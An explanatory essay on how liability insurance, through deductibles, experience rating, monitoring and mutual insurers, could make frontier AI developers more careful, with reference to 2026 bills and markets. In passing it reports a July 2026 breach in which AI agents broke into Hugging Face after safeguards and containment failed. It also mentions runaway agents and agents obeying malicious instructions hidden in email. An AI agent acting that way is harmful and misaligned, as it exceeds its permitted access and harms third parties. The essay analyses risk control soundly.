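Weil argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, are largely the same ones that reduce extreme risks. Weil's example is the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weakened safeguards and failed containment allowed the breach, and both could also lead to something far worse. But some precautions against extreme risks, such as stopping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, would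 do little to reduce everyday claims.

Public help also creates moral hazard. If liability is capped, neither the developer nor its insurer pays for harm above the cap. Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap well above its assets would not reduce that amount. This is right for start-ups, but for the largest companies such a cap would have to be in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout also suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful, because they can usefully spend only so much on safety. Trout gives no data for this claim, and in the earlier formula care keeps rising with the stake.

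A government backstop, in which the state pays for losses above a certain level, has the same effect unless the state charges for it. The American terrorism insurance programme that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a straight subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it created moral hazard. They contrast it with Price-Anderson, which has earned the government a modest profit.

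### The market and the law in late 2026

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes this trend as a threat to the technology's spread. Some insurers sell specialised cover instead. According to Weil, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, Lloyd's underwriters back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers cover fraud that uses deepfakes. These products fall far short of what Trout's deep mandate would require. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, but only if the insurers work together.

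No American law appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists nine sections, none of which requires insurance. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, and would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

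Weil says a simple amendment could connect this system to insurance, but drafting it might not be simple. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and bars large developers from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. An insurer with $2 billion at stake in a developer's safety has a financial interest by design, so the amendment would need to say how these rules apply to insurers.

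Other proposals concern who can be sued. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Such laws would affect what any mandatory insurance pays, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder owes. At present, few precedents establish what a developer owes when an agent causes harm.

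The White House changed direction during the autumn. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new rules. On 9 October, the president's AI task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix security incidents. A month later, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report incidents more freely, according to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). Because that advice concerns action by regulators, it would not stop victims from suing, and compulsory liability insurance would mainly cover victims' claims.

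## Deductibles, monitoring and experience rating, and whether they would work on AI developers

Insurers have several ways to keep policyholders careful, and these differ mainly in how much the insurer has to know. A deductible requires almost no knowledge of the policyholder's precautions, experience rating requires a record of claims, and monitoring requires the insurer to see and understand what the policyholder does.

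### Deductibles and coinsurance

With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of any loss. Arrow proved in the appendix to his 1963 paper that deductibles and coinsurance can both make sense even if insurance doesn't affect behaviour.

The household from the first section owns $100,000, and its utility is the square root of its wealth. If it is uninsured and faces equal chances of a small fire costing $10,000 and a large one costing $64,000, an extra dollar is worth 58 per cent more to it after the large fire than after the small one. The household can therefore improve any policy that pays for the small fire but leaves it poorer after the large one, by moving a dollar of cover from the small fire to the large. The expected payout and the premium stay the same. The best policy sets a floor on the household's wealth. It pays nothing if a loss leaves the household above the floor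 and otherwise makes up the difference, which amounts to full cover above a deductible.

The household in this proof wants a deductible because the premium covers the insurer's costs as well as the expected payout. If the premium equaled the expected payout, the household would insure in full. The proof does not assume that insurance makes anyone careless. Arrow's second result, which he credited to Borch, concerns an insurer that is also risk-averse but has no costs apart from claims. The best policy then pays part of each extra dollar of loss, because two risk-averse parties do better to share the risk.

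*Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules* (Huberman, Mayers and Smith, 1983) showed that the first result depends on the kind of costs an insurer has. If these include fixed costs and economies of scale, deductibles are not optimal without moral hazard. But the policy that would be optimal creates moral hazard, which a deductible controls. For a large AI developer, controlling moral hazard is the only reason for a deductible that matters much, since a risk-neutral company would not choose to buy cover above the fair price.

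In the running example, where an accident costs $1,000 million, the firm with assets of 250 still spends 4 on care if it bears the first 250 itself and insures the rest at a flat premium. Now suppose that the premium also reflects 52 per cent of the insured expected loss. The firm then chooses its care as if it stood to lose

250 + 0.52 × 750 = 640,

so it spends 7, and expected harm falls from 20 to 12.5. With the deductible, a premium that reflects any of the expected loss makes the firm more careful than no insurance would, whereas under full cover it has to reflect more than 25 per cent.

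According to Trout, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout grants that they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour. The RAND experiment supports this reply, since making patients pay the first 25 per cent of the bill accounted for most of the fall in spending. The objection still matters for a mandate, because the deductible in the example only preserves the care the firm would have taken anyway, and all of the improvement comes from the premium.

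A deductible also works less well for a rich developer. If the firm could pay the whole loss of 1,000 itself, it would spend 9 on care without insurance but only 4 with a deductible of 250 and a flat premium. A start-up may have spent the money it needs for the deductible by the time a claim arrives, so the law could require it to deposit that amount in advance.

Once the damage exceeds the deductible, the firm has no financial reason to limit it. With a deductible of 250, a developer whose runaway agent had already done 250 of damage would save nothing by shutting it down quickly. With 25 per cent coinsurance instead, the developer would still pay 250 in the worst case, a loss of 1,000, but it would save 25 cents for every dollar of damage it prevented.

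Liability insurers do not always use these tools. *Liability and Liability Insurance* (2014) notes that doctors' malpractice policies typically had neither deductibles nor coinsurance, contrary to what the theory predicts. Cyber insurers do keep their deductibles high, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

### Experience rating

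An insurer that uses experience rating charges more to policyholders who have made more claims, so a claim costs the policyholder money even if the insurer pays it in full. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, found that a large American car insurer raised premiums by 10 to 50 per cent after a recent claim. Drivers could not avoid the increase by switching insurers, because industry databases record claims and other insurers also charge more after one.

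A single claim may be bad luck, so actuaries blend the policyholder's own record with the average for similar policyholders:

expected claims = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × class average.

The weight Z, which actuaries call credibility, is n/(n + K) after n years. K is the year-to-year variance in one policyholder's claims, averaged over the class, divided by the variance in true risk between policyholders. When luck accounts for more of the variation in claims, K is larger and the insurer needs more years of data before it can give a policyholder's record much weight.

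Suppose that half the firms in a class average 10 small claims a year and the other half 20, and that claims arrive independently. K is then 15/25, or 0.6, and after one year the firm's own record gets a weight of 62.5 per cent. Suppose instead that half the firms have a 1 per cent chance each year of a single disaster and the other half a 2 per cent chance. Over ten years, a safer firm has a 90 per cent chance of making no claim, and a riskier one has an 82 per cent chance. K is 590, so after ten years the firm's own record gets a weight of less than 2 per cent. If the disaster would cost 1,000, ten years without a claim lower the premium from 15 to 14.75, while the fair premium is 10 for a safer firm and 20 for a riskier one.

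An AI developer's record would be even less useful, because most of it would concern models the developer had since replaced. An insurer also could not recover the cost of a disaster through later premiums if the disaster had bankrupted the developer. Experience rating could still work for frequent, modest losses, such as those from AI agents sending payments to the wrong account.

Some claims also arrive too late to affect the premium. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits followed decades later. Trout points out that the responsible firm may no longer exist by then, in which case it can't pay a deductible or a higher premium. Underwriters may charge too little for such risks because their successors will have to deal with the claims. Faulty code written by an AI agent could likewise go unnoticed in a hospital's software for years.

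Insurers can protect themselves from late claims with a claims-made policy, which covers only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. The older occurrence policy covers incidents that happened during the policy period, whenever the claim arrives. Claims-made policies are easier to price, but if a developer stopped buying cover, victims who claimed later might have nobody to pay them.

### Monitoring

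An insurer that monitors precautions can adjust the premium before anything goes wrong. Jin and Vasserman studied more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. In return for a possible discount, new customers could plug a device into their cars for up to six months that recorded mileage, speed, night driving and hard braking. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims in different periods and estimated that drivers were 30 per cent safer while the insurer was monitoring them.

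That effect accounts for 64 per cent of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest seems to arise because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. But few drivers did so, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked monitoring as much as losing $93. A developer with trade secrets to protect has more reason to refuse, which is an argument for including inspection in any insurance mandate.

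Insurance for underground fuel tanks provides evidence about firms. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners, mostly petrol stations, to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan and some neighbouring states set up public funds that provided this cover at a price unrelated to risk. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks.

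Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that after the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent in Michigan relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. Over eight years, Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners had closed or replaced tanks that were likely to leak. Owners had to have cover both before and after the change, so the study is strong evidence that risk-based premiums increase care, but it does not compare insured owners with uninsured ones.

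Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, add that insurance can lead small firms to take efficient precautions where fines fail because the firms lack the assets to pay them.

Insurers could price coverage for fuel tanks well because they knew what to look for. Bare steel corrodes, but a double-walled tank of reinforced fibreglass hardly does. Nobody knows as well what to look for in frontier AI. Schwarcz and Wolff see little consensus on how to make most AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

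Nuclear power is a closer precedent, since its disasters are also rare. When American Nuclear Insurers inspects a plant, it calculates an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. The inspectors do seem to be measuring safety, since Trout reports that this factor correlates with the federal regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

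Insurers also judged the overall danger of a reactor accident well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000, and a 1992 review of incidents found that the insurers had been closer. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster without a long record of claims, though they had known for decades which disaster to worry about. Before September 2001, by contrast, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

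Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that AI is easier to study than a reactor because insurers can cheaply attack a working system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). That is true of common failures, since an insurer can count, for example, how often an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an email. But a model that passes every test may still be capable of a disaster that no tester thought to check for.

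### Shared testing and mutual insurers

Insurers can also fund a shared testing laboratory, as they did with Underwriters Laboratories, so that each avoids the cost of building its own. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did. Trout and colleagues want insurers to create a body for AI modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars.

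Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have a stronger incentive to monitor. If five developers in a mutual split the cost of claims equally and one causes a claim of 1,000, the other four pay 800 of it, so they have good reason to inspect the fifth. They also understand its work better than an outside insurer would. Trout finds that nearly all the most prominent cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, and suggests that developers could lend engineers to a mutual, as nuclear operators have done.

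The members of an AI mutual would also be fierce competitors, who might not want each other's engineers examining their unreleased models, and they might all overlook the same risks. Trout points out that courts applying negligence law often judge a firm by its industry's usual practice, so a mutual that insured the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping that standard low. It would have reason to bring the worst developers up to the standard, but less reason to fund research that might raise it. Strict liability would remove this problem, because developers would have to pay for the harm they caused whatever their competitors did.

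### The record of cyber insurance

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the market grew but did little to improve security, and that AI insurance would probably do little to improve safety either.

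Cyber insurers rely mainly on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. Better inspections cost money and annoy clients, who can go to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore base premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before (k in the earlier formula is close to zero).

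Insurers also don't always learn from their own claims. The lawyers they provide after a breach sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the information. Trout agrees and adds that these lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the breached company. This reduces the insurer's liability but makes another breach more likely.

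Trout is more optimistic about the rest of the record. Some insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form. They have also agreed to require certain controls of every client, including multi-factor authentication. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, from Tech Policy Press, says multi-factor authentication became standard because insurers were nervous about covering attacks. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover an agent that lacked defences against malicious instructions.

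To enforce such conditions, the insurer only has to check that a safeguard is in place and working. But if it discovers a breach after an accident, it may refuse to pay, which would defeat the purpose of compulsory liability insurance. A mandate could require the insurer to pay the victims and then let it recover the money from the developer, as the companies that issued bonds in Texas usually could.

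Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4 per cent of premiums that year. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic. That can't be the whole explanation if ransomware claims were already surging in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff report. In any case, an insurer can profit without giving its clients any reason to be careful, if it charges enough on average.

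Trout's point that crude premiums still restrain activity is stronger. In the running example, a flat but fair premium for the 750 above the deductible raises the firm's total cost from 9 to 24, although its care stays at 4. This would work on a developer only if the premium rose with something related to danger, such as how widely people use a model. A premium based on revenue alone would penalise a popular, harmless product.

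Both sides want companies to disclose more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer it to an earlier bill that focused on liability, while Trout wants both disclosure and clearer liability. Reports of near misses would be especially useful to insurers because near misses should be more common than disasters, so insurers could learn more from them about a developer in a given year.

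### What AI insurers check in 2026

Allen writes that insurers don't know which AI models their clients run, what they use them for or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Allen also cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which found that generative AI failed three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and raised difficulties on five more.

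Policies that expressly cover AI are still rare. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect them to grow like cyber insurance, which went from almost nothing to a $16.5 billion business in the United States. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer are competing to help insurers price the risk. But Trout wrote in January that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover for the lawsuits they already faced.

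In July, Trout and colleagues recommended that insurers ask about an AI system's safeguards and the company's staff training, require red-teaming, and use the results to set premiums. They also recommended that insurers work with the developers of frontier models to track how clients use AI and whether their controls are working. Most of these recommendations concern businesses that use AI. A developer can supply independent evidence about its customers, but an insurer covering the developer itself would need another source.

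For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks that could hit many clients at once, such as the failure of a model they all depend on. Three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the models businesses use.
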